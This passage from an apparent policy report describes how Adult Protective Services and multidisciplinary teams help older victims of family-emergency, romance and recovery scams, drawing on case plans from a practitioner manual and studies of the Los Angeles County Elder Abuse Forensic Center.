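There are no results yet. Some provisions of the Australian Treasury's *Competition and Consumer (Scams Prevention Framework) Rules 2026* (2026) took effect in September, but most of the companies' duties should begin on 31 March 2027, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia scams prevention draft code and rules released* (2026).

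### What APS can repair

Two recent scams in Macomb County, Michigan, ended differently. In the village of Romeo, quick police action saved a 70-year-old man from losing $30,000 (Shaykhet, 2026, *Romeo police help senior recover $30,000 after sophisticated online scam*). Another older resident got full restitution for an $80,000 fraud after a 28-year-old man pleaded guilty (Carr, 2026, *Man sentenced in Macomb County $80K senior fraud scam*). That outcome required an offender whom a court could reach and who could pay.

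The third victim, a 90-year-old woman, lost nearly $7,000 to a romance scam and faced eviction. *Macomb County Elder Justice Alliance helps 90-year-old romance scam victim avoid eviction* (Clifford, 2026) describes how a local alliance helped her keep her home. Her loss was less than a fifth of the average in older people's FBI complaints. But losing her home at 90 could have been much worse than losing the money, and preventing the eviction did not depend on finding the scammer.

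APS has long experience helping clients who have lost money. If a client has sent her rent money to a scammer, a caseworker can look for emergency financial help, arrange meals and make sure she can still buy her medicine. These services work the same way whether the thief was a nephew or a caller abroad using a cloned voice.

#### A plan for a family-emergency scam

Carlson and Holt's manual includes an invented client called Eden, who is 80 and has early signs of a neurocognitive disorder. She believes her granddaughter is under arrest in Mexico City, because she thinks she has spoken to her on the phone. She has already posted one set of gift cards and bought more. A drugstore manager has told her it is a scam, but she doesn't believe it.

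The caseworker's first job is to help Eden ring her real granddaughter or the girl's parents, and to ask Eden to keep the remaining cards. The caseworker then finds out whether she has revealed any passwords or bank details and helps her report the crime. Later steps include call screening, a family code word for emergencies, regular visits and a check on whether she can still make financial decisions. Most of this is cheap, and the phone call alone might save the second set of cards.

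#### Breaking contact with a false sweetheart

A romance victim is harder to help because the caseworker is asking her to give up someone she loves. The manual tells caseworkers to talk about what the scammer did and avoid questions that sound like blame. "It sounds like they created a lot of pressure" is better than "Why did you send money?" A client who has doubts may respond to open questions, such as what made her trust this person. If she agrees, the caseworker can help her change her phone number, remove messaging apps and open a new bank account.

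For clients who will not break contact with the scammer, the manual recommends reducing the harm, for instance with spending limits, account alerts or a relative who can see the account but not use it. The client may still lose some money, which is uncomfortable for an agency whose job is protection. But a client may refuse further visits from a caseworker who insists on a complete break, and a limit of $200 a week could protect most of the client's savings.

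The plan also has to replace any companionship the scammer provided. Another invented client, Bill, lost his wife eight months ago, can barely walk after breaking his hip and has sent $5,000 to a woman he met on Facebook. Blocking her number leaves him as lonely as before, so the manual suggests social groups and, with his consent, a conversation with the people he trusts.

Caseworkers should try voluntary measures first and treat guardianship as a last resort. But the manual says that California may permit an involuntary measure when someone can still make decisions but cannot resist undue influence. That could cover some romance scam victims whom a capacity test alone would miss, though it raises the same worries about autonomy as any other way of overriding a competent adult.

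The manual is a sensible guide to practice, but it offers no evidence that clients with such a plan lose less money afterwards.

### The second scam

In a recovery scam, someone posing as a lawyer, a government official or a recovery firm offers to get an earlier victim's money back, usually for a fee. The FBI received 10,516 complaints about these scams in 2025, with losses of $1.4 billion. People aged 60 and over filed 2,529 of those complaints and reported losing $540 million.

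Those sums probably overstate what the recovery scammers took, because they may include losses from the original scam. If a man loses $200,000 to a fake trading platform and then pays a fake lawyer $5,000 to recover it, the total may rise by $205,000.

Recovery scams work partly because they resemble real help. Some scammers impersonate IC3, and the FBI warned in 2025 about fake versions of IC3's website. A genuine call from Operation Level Up must sound similar to a scam call, since a stranger says he is from the FBI and that the victim's money is in danger. Generative AI makes the imitation easier because a scammer can use it to produce a convincing law firm website, or letters and calls from an "agent", at very little cost.

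A victim can protect herself by hanging up and calling the FBI at a number she has looked up, but she may be too hopeful or too frightened to do that. A caseworker who has already met her is well placed to help. Before closing the case, the caseworker can warn her to expect offers to recover her money, explain that the FBI never charges for this, and agree with her on someone she will call before paying anyone.

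Shame makes a second loss more likely. Carlson and Holt describe a loop in which an isolated person falls for a scam, feels too ashamed to see friends, and so becomes more isolated and easier to deceive. If that is right, regular visits help prevent fraud as well as loneliness.

### Do teams do better than caseworkers alone?

Responding to a single scam can require a banker, a doctor, a detective and a caseworker. Multidisciplinary teams, such as elder abuse forensic centres, bring them together. The best-known studies of these teams' results concern the Los Angeles County Elder Abuse Forensic Center.

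*Holding Abusers Accountable* (Navarro, Gassoumis and Wilber, 2013) matched the centre's financial exploitation cases from 2007 to 2009 with similar cases that APS had handled in the usual way. Prosecutors received 22 percent of the centre's cases for review, compared with 3 percent of the others. Among the cases they received, they filed charges at similar rates in both groups. The team therefore seems to have brought prosecutors many more cases without lowering the quality of those cases.

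Matching makes the comparison fairer but cannot remove every difference between the cases. Caseworkers chose which cases to take to the centre, and they may have picked those with better evidence or a more determined victim. The study also measured prosecutions, not money returned or later losses. The benefit is probably much smaller for scams by strangers, because a team can't send a prosecutor a useful file on a caller nobody has identified.

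*Protecting Victims of Elder Financial Exploitation* (2015), by the same researchers, reports a similar difference in referrals for conservatorship, California's form of guardianship. The centre referred about 31 percent of clients to the public guardian, compared with 6 percent under usual care. A referral may be good for a man with dementia who would otherwise keep paying a scammer, but it is more worrying for a client who needs only a new phone number and someone to watch her account. The study cannot show how many clients were in each position.

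Teams that handle scams by strangers need members who can trace money and make arrests across a wide area. In November 2025, for example, the FBI's Elder Justice Task Force in San Diego led raids on an alleged international scam network, and officers arrested 19 people. Complaints to IC3 had helped the FBI identify more than 500 suspected or confirmed victims, with losses of over $40 million. A county forensic centre could not have carried out this operation alone, but it could have looked after the victims who lived nearby.
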